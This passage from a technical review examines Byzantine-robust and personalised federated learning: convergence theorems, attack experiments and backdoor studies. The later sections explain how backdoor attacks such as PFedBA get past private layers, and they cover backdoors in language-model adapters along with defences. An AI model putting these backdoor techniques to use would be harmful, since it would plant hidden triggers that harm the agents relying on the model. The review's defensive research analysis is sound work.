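where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. The distance to $w^*$ then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, all the way to zero, however different the agents' data are. With $\ell=10\mu$ and $c=1$, the limit on malicious agents is 5%.

This result is strong on resilience but weak on the benefit of collaborating. The formal version requires every honest agent to meet the condition with $\mu$ separately, while the informal version requires it only of the average. An agent that meets the condition could find $w^*$ alone by following its own gradients. The theorem also concerns training losses, and Mishchenko and colleagues say they left out the statistical effect of cooperation.

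The theory also assumes that $F_i$ behaves like the gradient of a smooth convex function. Mishchenko and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in which each agent adds a private term to the shared prediction. A private head instead multiplies the shared features, and in the example of A and B, the assumption holds only when $w$ is between 0 and about 1.7.

Agents rarely fit their output layers exactly. Without attackers, a good approximation is enough, and the number of local steps needed to reach it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The theorem on attackers does not cover approximate fits, because it requires unbiased estimates of $F_i(w)$.

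The experiments on real data had no attackers. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. An adapter is a small private correction to the shared network.

| Data | Shared model | Private input layer | Private output layer | Private adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 93.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| Photographs of landmarks | 51.4 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 64.9 |
| Next word in a text | 23.8 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 24.8 |

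The choice of the private part clearly matters, at least for the landmarks, where every agent with an adapter reached 100% accuracy on its training data, as expected in an overpersonalised problem. The comparison does not include local training.

### Robust training of a nonlinear representation

Le and Moothedath (2025), in *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning*, tested this design on a neural network under attack. Their agents share every layer except the output layer, and the server combines the shared layers with the geometric median or Krum. The malicious agents only add Gaussian noise to their updates, which is a mild attack. Le and Moothedath also gave the trained representation to new agents with little data, which then only had to train an output layer.

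Toso and colleagues prove a guarantee for nonlinear representations, noisy data and arbitrary messages. They assume that each honest agent's outcomes follow

$$Y = h_i^*\phi_{w^*}(X) + \text{noise},$$

with the same $w^*$ for all and a different head $h_i^*$ for each. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the current $w$ to the agents.
2. Each honest agent draws a batch of $m$ samples and finds the head that fits them best with the current features.
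3. It draws another batch of $m$ samples and computes the gradient of its loss with respect to $w$, keeping the new head fixed.
4. It adds this gradient to its momentum and sends the momentum to the server. Malicious agents send anything.
5. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to all the messages and takes a step along the result.

The agents use separate batches to fit the head and compute the gradient because a head partly fits the noise in its training samples. A gradient computed from the same samples would contain the same noise, which would complicate the proof. Toso and colleagues note that in practice agents can reuse one dataset or divide it.

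### Why no permanent error remains

Earlier theorems assume a limit $G^2$ on the spread of the honest gradients. Toso and colleagues instead bound the spread during training. Let $\bar G$ be its average over $T$ rounds, and let $\bar Q$ be the average squared size of the honest agents' mean gradient for $w$, with the expectation taken over inputs. Leaving out constants, the proof combines two inequalities:

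$$\bar G \lesssim \bar Q + \text{other errors}, \qquad \bar Q \lesssim \kappa\,\bar G + \text{other errors}.$$

The left inequality bounds the disagreement among honest agents by how much the representation still has to improve, plus errors due to the starting point, limited samples and noisy gradients. The right inequality limits how much attackers can slow this improvement to a multiple of κ times the disagreement. Substituting the left inequality into the right one puts a multiple of $\kappa\bar Q$ on the right-hand side. If κ is small enough, this term is at most half of $\bar Q$ and can be moved to the left.

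With a step size of order $1/\sqrt T$, the result is

$$\bar Q \lesssim \frac{\Delta_0}{\sqrt T} + \kappa\left(\frac{c\,d_w}{mN} + \frac{\sigma^2\max(d_w,d_h)}{m}\right) + \left(\kappa+\kappa^2+\frac{1+\kappa}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt T}$$

with high probability, where $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithms and

- $\Delta_0$ measures how far training starts from the solution,
- $d_w$ and $d_h$ are the numbers of parameters in the representation and in one head,
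- $N$ is the number of honest agents,
- $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcomes, and $c$ depends on that noise and on the size of the predictions,
- $\sigma_g^2$ is the noise in the gradients.

The terms with $\Delta_0$ and $\sigma_g^2$ shrink with more rounds, and adding honest agents reduces the part of the gradient noise that doesn't depend on κ. The middle terms come from limited data and shrink with larger batches. Honest agents with different samples get slightly different estimates of even a common representation, and attackers can exploit these differences. The guarantee has no term corresponding to the lower bound of order $(f/n)G^2$ for a shared model.

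The theorem assumes that agents draw fresh samples in every round. If an agent has to divide a fixed dataset among the rounds, more rounds mean smaller batches. With the best trade-off between the number of rounds and batch size, halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

### Whether an agent gains over local training

A corollary bounds the average squared prediction error of the honest agents, not counting the noise in the outcomes. Apart from terms that shrink with the number of rounds, the error is at most of order

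$$(1+\kappa+\kappa^2)\left(\frac{c\,d_w}{mN} + \frac{\sigma^2\max(d_w,d_h)}{m}\right).$$

An agent that fitted both parts alone to $m$ samples would typically have an error of order $\sigma^2(d_w+d_h)/m$. The corollary's guarantee is no better, because its last term also contains $d_w/m$, rather than the $d_w/(Nm)$ that would reflect help from other agents.

The proof seems to support a better bound. In the appendix, every term with $d_w/m$ has a factor of κ in front of it, which the corollary drops. Keeping that factor gives

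$$\frac{c\,d_w}{mN} + \frac{\sigma^2 d_h}{m} + \kappa\,\frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{m}.$$

Each agent's small head then has the same data error as in local training, but the data error for the shared representation is multiplied by $1/N + κ$, where κ is the share that attackers add. With 50 honest and 5 malicious agents, κ is at least 0.11, so collaborating could still reduce the representation's data error to about an eighth of its value in local training, ignoring constants.

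Even this comparison is biased towards collaboration, because it gives the agent training alone only one batch. In the theorem's setting, an agent receives two new batches per round and could pool all the batches from every round if it trained alone. The bound is also an average over honest agents, so some of them may still do worse by collaborating than by training alone.

For classification, Toso and colleagues assume that the probability of the most likely class always exceeds that of the next by at least $\gamma$. The share of inputs on which an agent's model disagrees with the best possible classifier is then at most $2/\gamma^2$ times the prediction error. For $\gamma = 0.2$, that factor is 50.

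### What the assumptions rule out

The guarantee requires all honest agents to need the same features. Suppose B's outcome is $-(x_1-x_2)$ instead. If training starts at $w=0$, it ends at $w=1$, the value A needs, because A's gradients are larger. A's feature contains no information about B's outcome, so B's best head is 0, which makes B's gradient 0 too. The honest gradients then agree perfectly, but B's model predicts 0 for every input, although B could have fitted its data perfectly by training alone. This can happen even if a robust rule keeps B's updates.

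Training must also start close to the right representation and stay there, which Toso and colleagues assume but do not prove. In the original example, where A and B need the same feature, starting at $w=-2$ gives them gradients of 0.48 and 0.12. Both push $w$ further down, away from the correct value, and it keeps falling. The feature ends up depending almost entirely on $x_2$, which leaves half of the variation in each outcome unexplained.

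Fitting the heads exactly matters because an error in a head makes the agents' gradients disagree again. If $w$ is already 1 but A's head is 2.2 instead of 2, A's gradient is 0.44 while B's is 0. Toso and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect heads to future work. Their experiments do not exactly meet the assumption of perfectly fitted heads, because they train the heads with stochastic gradient descent.

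The limit on κ is probably the most restrictive condition. It depends on several properties of the problem, but its definition implies that it can never exceed

$$\frac{C}{q(1+r^2)},$$

where $r$ is the number of features, $q$ is the number of outputs and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With 64 features and ten classes, as in one of the experiments, the limit is at most $C/40{,}970$. If $C$ were 1, a single attacker would require a system of about 41,000 agents. Toso and colleagues do not know whether a limit of this kind is unavoidable. For a shared regression model, related work replaced it with a minimum number of samples.

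The proof also requires every change to $w$ near $w^*$ to change the predictions. Toso and colleagues tested networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights going into a hidden unit of such a network and halving those coming out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so the theorem does not cover these networks.

Some of these conditions are stricter than the method needs. One of them limits how strongly errors in the heads may affect the gradient for $w$. The example of A and B violates this condition even when every input is 1 or −1, yet training from $w=0$ works perfectly.

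### The experiments of 2026

Toso and colleagues compared private heads with a single shared model, using the same network, attacks and aggregation rules for both. In every round of the image tests, 5 of the 55 participating agents (9%) were malicious. The attacks were ALIE and Mimic, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean.

For CIFAR-10, they divided the images among 100 honest agents, each with 500 training images from only two of the ten classes. For FEMNIST, each agent had one writer's data. With the usual cross-entropy loss, private heads raised the average accuracy on the agents' own test data by 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 18.9 to 22.1 points on FEMNIST. The table shows some of these accuracies in per cent.

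| Data and attack | Aggregation rule after mixing | Shared model | Private heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | Krum | 46.4 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | Trimmed mean | 47.2 | 88.5 |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | Krum | 73.0 | 91.9 |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | Trimmed mean | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | Krum | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | Trimmed mean | 70.7 | 92.5 |

The large gains on CIFAR-10 are measured against a shared model that was easy to beat. An agent that labelled every image with the more common of its two classes would be right at least half the time, which is better than the shared model's 46% or 47%. A private head can quickly learn which two classes its agent has, even with mediocre features. Much of the gain may therefore come from personalisation alone, rather than from a representation that survived the attack.

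Toso and colleagues did not compare their method with local training or with any other personalised method. The lack of a comparison with local training is especially serious on CIFAR-10, because an agent with 500 images can fairly easily learn to tell two classes apart. The tests therefore don't show whether these agents gained anything from each other.

Another FEMNIST test gives better evidence of resilience. With five attackers using Mimic and only ten honest agents per round, private heads kept accuracy near 90%, even though a third of the agents were malicious. The shared model did much worse. As the number of honest agents grew, accuracy with private heads approached its level without an attack. Adding honest agents provided more honest data but also lowered the proportion of attackers, so the test can't separate the two effects.

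In another test, 139 schools predicted exam scores, with 20 honest and 5 malicious agents per round. With private heads, the mean squared error in standardised units was about 0.63 under both the ALIE and Mimic attacks. With a shared model, it was 0.76 to 0.77 under ALIE and 0.65 under Mimic. The difference between the two under Mimic is about as large as the standard deviation across the three runs, so it may be due to chance.

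This test included one crude form of local learning, which predicted each school's average score for all its pupils. Its error was 0.88, and private heads did considerably better. But a school that trained a model on its own pupils' data would probably also have had an error below 0.88.

An agent that keeps its output layer private can still be harmed through the shared layers. For example, an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor in them.

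### Features that agents share only roughly

*Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) drops the assumption that all honest agents need exactly the same features. It studies linear regression with $d$ inputs, where each honest agent's true coefficients $\beta_i$ lie in an $r$-dimensional space that may differ between agents. The difference $h$ is the sine of the largest angle between any honest agent's space and a common central one. At $h=0$ the honest agents share a representation exactly, and $h=0.1$ allows each agent's space to differ from the central space by about 6 degrees. Malicious agents' data can follow any distribution.

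Their method, called RAS, needs only one exchange of information:

1. Each agent fits a regression to its own data.
2. A singular value decomposition of all the estimated coefficients finds the directions in which they vary most. The method keeps every direction whose strength exceeds a threshold based on the noise and on $h$.
3. Each agent fits its coefficients again within the space of these directions. It then makes a final fit with all $d$ inputs and a penalty on the distance from that result.

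Unusually, this method doesn't try to exclude the attackers. If they report extreme coefficients, it keeps their directions along with the honest ones. The extra directions do limited harm because each agent decides from its own data how much to use them. For example, if there are 100 inputs, the honest agents need 5 directions, and 10 attackers add one each, every agent fits 15 coefficients instead of the 100 it would have to fit alone.

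If the honest coefficient vectors have similar lengths of about 1 and are well spread over the $r$ directions, the error of every honest agent is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k+\log n}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d\,r}{m(n-f)}} + h\sqrt r,\;\; \sqrt{\frac{d+\log n}{m}}\right\}$$

with high probability. Here $m$ is the number of samples per agent, and $k$ is at most $r+f$, or $r$ plus the number of directions the attackers' estimates span if that is smaller. It also never exceeds $d$ or $n$.

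The last expression is the error of local training, so collaboration can raise the error by at most a constant factor. This bound holds because the pull of the penalty in the final fit has a fixed maximum, as in lp-proj with $p=1$. Huang and colleagues set this maximum so that the penalty can move an agent's model by no more than about the error the agent would have had training alone.

Unlike the bounds of Toso and colleagues, this bound holds for every honest agent and does not require a small share of attackers. The usual requirement that attackers make up less than half of the agents does not apply, because the method looks for a space that contains the honest agents' directions instead of an average that the majority determines. The number of directions that attackers add matters more than the number of attackers.

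In simulations with 100 agents, Huang and colleagues made up to 80% of them malicious. In one setting, with 80 inputs, 150 samples per agent and 10 honest directions, the malicious agents' coefficients were up to ten times as large as the honest ones. RAS had a lower maximum error over the honest agents than local training at every share of malicious agents tested. However, the malicious agents' coefficients here all lay in the same 10-dimensional space, so $k$ was at most 20. If 80 malicious agents had chosen independent directions, $k$ could have reached 80, and the bound would not have guaranteed any improvement over local training.

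Differences between honest agents can also cancel the benefit of collaboration. Collaboration helps only if $h$ is well below $\sqrt{(d+\log n)/m}$. With 100 inputs and 100 agents, this limit is about 0.5 for 400 samples per agent and 0.1 for 10,000. Agents with plenty of data therefore benefit only when differences are small, because their local estimates are already good.

The guarantee does not cover agents with very little data, because it requires the number of samples per agent, $m$, to be at least of order $d+\log n$. An agent with 1,000 inputs would need at least on the order of 1,000 samples. FedRep's guarantee covers agents with about 15 samples, but only when there are no attacks.

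## Experiments with attacks on personalised models

The guarantees for personal models limit an agent's average error, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without raising that error. For example, a jointly trained phishing filter could catch ordinary fraudulent websites but let through any site that carries a certain mark, called the trigger.

Early tests suggested that agents could block backdoors by keeping part of the model private. Later attacks got past this protection.

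### Why test accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs that an agent meets contain the trigger, and the model's error rate on all other inputs is $e$. Even if the backdoor works every time, the agent's overall error rate is at most

$$(1-p)\,e + p,$$

so the backdoor adds at most $p$. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, that is 0.001 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 such inputs has only about a 1% chance of containing the trigger at all. This rarity doesn't hinder the attacker, who can add the trigger to an input on purpose once the model is in use.

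An agent's model can therefore have a low local risk $\mathcal{R}_i$ and still contain a working backdoor. The same problem affects agents that use held-out data to choose their collaboration weight λ. This limits how much accuracy they can lose, whatever the attackers send. But a backdoored shared model may be very accurate on the held-out data, which would lead the agents to rely on it more. Local training avoids the backdoor if the agent's own data are clean.

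Experimenters know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. When there are ten classes, a rate of about 10% may not be evidence that the attack worked. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports rates of 6.5% to 11.5% on CIFAR-10 images for models trained without any attacker.

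### Six methods against one malicious agent

In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran 600 experiments with four attacks and six personalised methods. They used FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with 200 agents, and CIFAR-10 with 100 agents. The server picked 10% of the agents in each of 1,000 rounds. A single malicious agent took part in every tenth round and could change only its own training data.

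In four of the methods, agents share the whole model:

- With fine-tuning, each agent continues to train the finished shared model on its own data.
- Ditto and pFedMe hold each personal model near a shared one.
- FedEM trains several shared models, and each agent uses its own mixture of them.

The other two methods keep some layers private. FedRep does this with the output layer, and FedBN with the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals that pass between other layers.

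Sharing the whole model gave little or no protection. With the larger of two networks on CIFAR-10, the most effective attack, called Blended, succeeded 97.5% of the time against an ordinary shared model and 95.6% against Ditto, which had coped fairly well with attacks on accuracy in its own experiments. (According to the text of the paper, Blended exceeded 90% on both networks, but a table gives about 77% for the smaller one.)

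Partial sharing did much better. FedRep kept Blended below 20% and the other three attacks below 10%. FedBN kept all four below 20% on the larger network. None of the attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs under any method, so the agents would have had no warning.

Qin and colleagues also tried standard defences on the shared model. Tight limits on the size of updates, added noise and Krum all made the Blended attack less successful, but they also seriously reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum preserved more accuracy but failed to stop the attack.

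### Why private layers helped

To find out why FedRep worked, Qin and colleagues plotted the features that its shared layers computed for images from the malicious agent and four honest ones. Most of the images with the trigger formed a single cluster, so the shared layers had learned to recognise the trigger. But the honest agents had trained their output layers only on clean data, which never linked the trigger to the attacker's target class, so FedRep blocked the backdoor's effect without removing the backdoor from the shared layers.

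FedBN's protection depended on differences between the agents' data. These differences produce different normalisation layers, and Qin and colleagues argue that a trigger therefore does not activate the same neurons in an honest agent's model as in the attacker's. When they distributed the classes evenly among the agents, attacks succeeded more often, and FedBN no longer protected the larger network.

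The methods that share the whole model were hard to improve. Reducing Ditto's pull strength from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the attack's success rate only slightly and made training much slower. pFedMe had seemed somewhat resistant, but the attack's success rate rose by 15% when agents trained for six local passes per round instead of three. Fine-tuning for up to 50 passes made no difference. Qin and colleagues suggest that each agent had too few clean samples to remove the backdoor this way.

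They then proposed Simple-Tuning, in which each agent discards the finished model's output layer and trains a new one from a random start on its own data. The table gives attack success rates (%) for a shared model trained by federated averaging on CIFAR-10.

| Network and attack | Original model | Output layer retrained | Output layer reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, BadNet | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
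| Larger, Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Smaller, BadNet | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Smaller, Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Resetting the layer also raised accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.6 to 3 percentage points. Retraining on the same clean data without the reset had almost no effect.

Qin and colleagues conclude that more personalised models are more robust. Judging by their results, though, robustness seems to depend more narrowly on whether an agent has layers that the attacker never influenced, not even through their starting values. Weakening Ditto's pull towards the global model also makes models more personal, but it hardly improved robustness.

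Even with a fresh output layer, the backdoor attack still had a success rate of 39% to 47% on the larger network. The shared layers had probably made triggered images resemble images of the target class, so an honest agent's new output layer put them in that class too. The accuracy gains from private output layers on CIFAR-10 in 2026 are therefore not evidence that these layers protect against backdoors.

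### Attacks designed for personalised models

Qin and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could get past FedRep and Simple-Tuning. The same year, *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) introduced BapFL, an attack on systems that share only part of the model. In *BDPFL*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured BapFL's success rate without any defence at 96% on handwritten digits, 79% on clothing images and 64% on CIFAR-10.

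Lyu and colleagues' attack, PFedBA, was more general. They tested it on four datasets and ten personalised methods, including FedRep and FedBN. Ten of the 100 agents were malicious and could manipulate both their data and their updates. PFedBA succeeded at least 82.7% of the time in each of the 40 combinations. Accuracy on ordinary inputs mostly stayed within one percentage point of its level without an attack.

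The table gives success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 without extra defences. The column for older attacks shows the most successful of five.

| Method | Private part | No attack | Older attacks | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | 6.6 | 64.3 | 98.7 |
| Ditto | None | 8.3 | 72.1 | 99.7 |
| FedBN | Normalisation layers | 6.6 | 61.8 | 98.7 |
| FedRep | Output layer | 7.2 | 73.7 | 99.4 |

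Partial sharing had no clear advantage here, even against the older attacks. It did help on clothing images, where the older attacks reached at most 38% against FedRep, compared with up to 63% against fine-tuning. However, PFedBA still reached 93% against FedRep.

The two studies' results may differ partly because Lyu and colleagues used ten malicious agents instead of one. The simplest of the older attacks, in which malicious agents trained on poisoned data and sent the result, succeeded 60% of the time against FedRep on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 20% for the single attacker of Qin and colleagues. FedRep's protection may therefore have been fragile even against attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

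Combining personalisation with robust aggregation didn't stop PFedBA. On clothing images, PFedBA succeeded against FedRep 87% to 92% of the time, whichever of four defences the server used, including the trimmed mean and multi-Krum. With the trimmed mean, none of the older attacks succeeded more than 19% of the time. When honest agents used either of two methods to clean their own models, PFedBA's success rate was still at least 70% in every test.

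The malicious models in PFedBA were closer to a backdoor-free model than those in any of the older attacks, which helps explain why the defences missed them. Even a robust rule with a small coefficient κ lets attackers move the shared model a little, and that can be enough to plant a backdoor.

PFedBA was also effective with fewer attackers. When 5% of agents were malicious, it succeeded more than 70% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and the clothing images, whether or not the server used a defence.

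More recent studies follow the same pattern. *BAPFL* (2025) examines systems in which agents exchange prototypes (typical feature values for each class). These systems strongly resisted conventional backdoor attacks but were vulnerable to one designed for them. *DCInject* (2026) likewise concludes that attackers can systematically bypass the presumed robustness of personalised learning.

### A defence that compares two models

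BDPFL, the defence proposed by Zhu and colleagues, gives every agent a personal model and a separate model for sharing. One round of training works as follows:

1. The agent receives the shared model and trains both models on its own data. Each model also learns to match the other's predictions.
2. The agent computes heatmaps for several layers of both models. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that most affect the model's decision. Training penalises differences between the two models' heatmaps.
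3. The agent returns only the model for sharing, and the server combines it with the others.

The penalty on layer $l$ can have a reduced weight of $1/(1+\gamma l)$. With $\gamma = 1$, this is one half for the first layer and one fifth for the fourth. Zhu and colleagues assume that backdoors spread mainly through the deeper layers, so an agent should copy less from those. (Their text applies the reduced weight when the personal model learns from the shared one, but their formula applies it in the opposite direction.)

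Zhu and colleagues expect a backdoored model to focus on the trigger and a clean model to focus on meaningful features, so matching their heatmaps should weaken the backdoor. It is less clear why this would work when honest agents have only clean images, because both models may focus on the same features in those images.

The measured effect was large, however. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

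| Data | BapFL, no defence | BapFL, with BDPFL | PFedBA, no defence | PFedBA, with BDPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.2 | 2.1 | 98.7 | 3.7 |
| Clothing | 78.7 | 1.5 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.9 | 1.3 | 100 | 6.2 |

Against PFedBA on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary inputs was 86.1% with the defence and 85.8% without it. BDPFL also reduced the success rates of three older attacks from 53–82% to below 5%. Multi-Krum reduced them to 5–9%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 74–77%, compared with about 81% for BDPFL. Zhu and colleagues did not report results for multi-Krum against BapFL and PFedBA.

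The heatmaps contributed much of the protection. When Zhu and colleagues matched the layers' outputs directly, one of the older attacks succeeded 13% to 16% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% with heatmaps.

These tests were demanding in one respect, because malicious agents supplied 30% of the updates. Only three of the 100 agents were malicious, but all three were among the ten participants in every round.

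The evidence still comes only from the developers of the defence. They report that it also works against attacks that make the heatmaps of backdoored and clean models look alike, but they have no proof that it would withstand a new attack. The success rates also may not describe the personal models, because the paper sets its accuracy goal for the shared model and lists that model as the algorithm's output. The rates are not directly comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues either, whose models scored higher than most of the BDPFL results even without an attack.

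Zhu and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues did not compare their results with local training, so their tests do not show how much accuracy an agent gained in return for the risk of a backdoor.

### Language models with adapters

Organisations often adapt a large language model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while the original model stays fixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses poisoned training data to show that an adapter alone can carry a backdoor, although it studies adapters that people download from public sites, not joint training.

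Agents can also train an adapter together, as in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026), which uses the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The malicious agents, between 20% and 50% of the total, train on harmful conversations instead of planting a backdoor. The proposed defence trains a classifier to recognise malicious adapter updates.

*FedGraph* (Chen and Ji, 2026) studies backdoors. Chen and Ji found that malicious agents' updates tend to be very similar to each other, while honest updates are more varied. Their defence represents the agents as a graph, uses the relations between updates to identify suspicious agents, and reduces those agents' influence. They report that it significantly improves protection.

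In a personalised system, several hospitals with the same unusual patients might also send very similar updates, and the defence could then suppress honest agents that have good reason to collaborate. Attackers might also learn to vary their updates.

A backdoor can enter a model even without a malicious agent. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers honest organisations that unknowingly have poisoned samples in their training data. They all cooperate to remove these samples without sharing their data. The paper treats this as a complement to defences against malicious agents and combines the two.

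No known study has tested backdoors in jointly trained language models whose agents keep personal adapters. The results for images suggest that a private adapter would not be enough to protect an agent if attackers can influence the parts of the model that agents share, but those results come from much smaller networks and a different kind of data.

### How the tests compare with systems in use

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most attack research assumes far too many malicious agents. Federated learning was already used in Google's phone keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at WeBank, a Chinese bank. The keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the agents, as research commonly assumes, would control 250 million phones.

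They estimate that attackers can realistically control at most 0.1% of agents if they only tamper with data, and 0.01% if they must break into devices to control the updates. These figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised devices. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion.

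The table compares these limits with the tests of backdoors.

| Setting | Agents | Malicious share of updates | What attackers control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 100 or 200 | 1% or 0.5% | Their own data |
| Lyu and colleagues, main tests | 100 | 10% | Data and updates |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 30% | Data and updates |
| Phones, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Thousands to billions | At most 0.1% | Their own data |
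| Phones, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Thousands to billions | At most 0.01% | Data and updates |

PFedBA's main tests use 10% attackers, which is a thousand times the realistic limit for attackers who control updates. Even its lowest share, 5%, is 500 times that limit. Qin and colleagues come much closer in their tests, with five to ten times the limit for attackers who only change data.

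Shejwalkar and colleagues found that attacks on accuracy did limited but not always negligible damage when the share of malicious agents was realistic. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, 0.1% of agents with poisoned data reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while 0.01% of agents with control of their own updates reduced it to 73.4%. With simple robust rules, even 1% of malicious agents usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. These experiments did not include backdoors or personalised models. The paper treats personalisation separately because personalisation cannot repair a badly corrupted shared model and needs a robust rule at the server.

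Later papers disagree about which assumptions are realistic, and no new measurements have settled the question. *BadSampler* (2024) adopts the ranges of Shejwalkar and colleagues and calls the rest of the literature "still far from practice". *XFED* (2026), citing earlier research, states that a successful attack on a real system typically requires about 20% of the agents, and argues that malware or a compromised software update could reach that many devices.

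Attackers also know more in most tests than they would in practice. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a phone uses a different model from the one it is helping to train, so an attacker can't study the model in training by querying the one in use. An attacker who only tampers with data knows neither the parameters nor the outputs of the model in training. Qin and colleagues tested attackers under this restriction, while both Lyu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues let attackers inspect the shared model.

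Distributed learning systems run by hospitals or banks have between 2 and 100 agents, so a single malicious agent is at least 1% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective at lowering accuracy in this setting, even with plain averaging. They also consider it unlikely that a member would manipulate its updates, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

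Their reassuring results on poisoned data do not extend to backdoors. In CIFAR-10 tests by Qin and colleagues, one agent in 100 changed only its own data, and its backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in the larger shared model. A group of hospitals could face the same situation if one member held poisoned samples, even unknowingly. Private output layers offered good protection in that test, but PFedBA overcame them when attackers had more agents and control over the updates. No known study has tested a deployed personalised system under attack.
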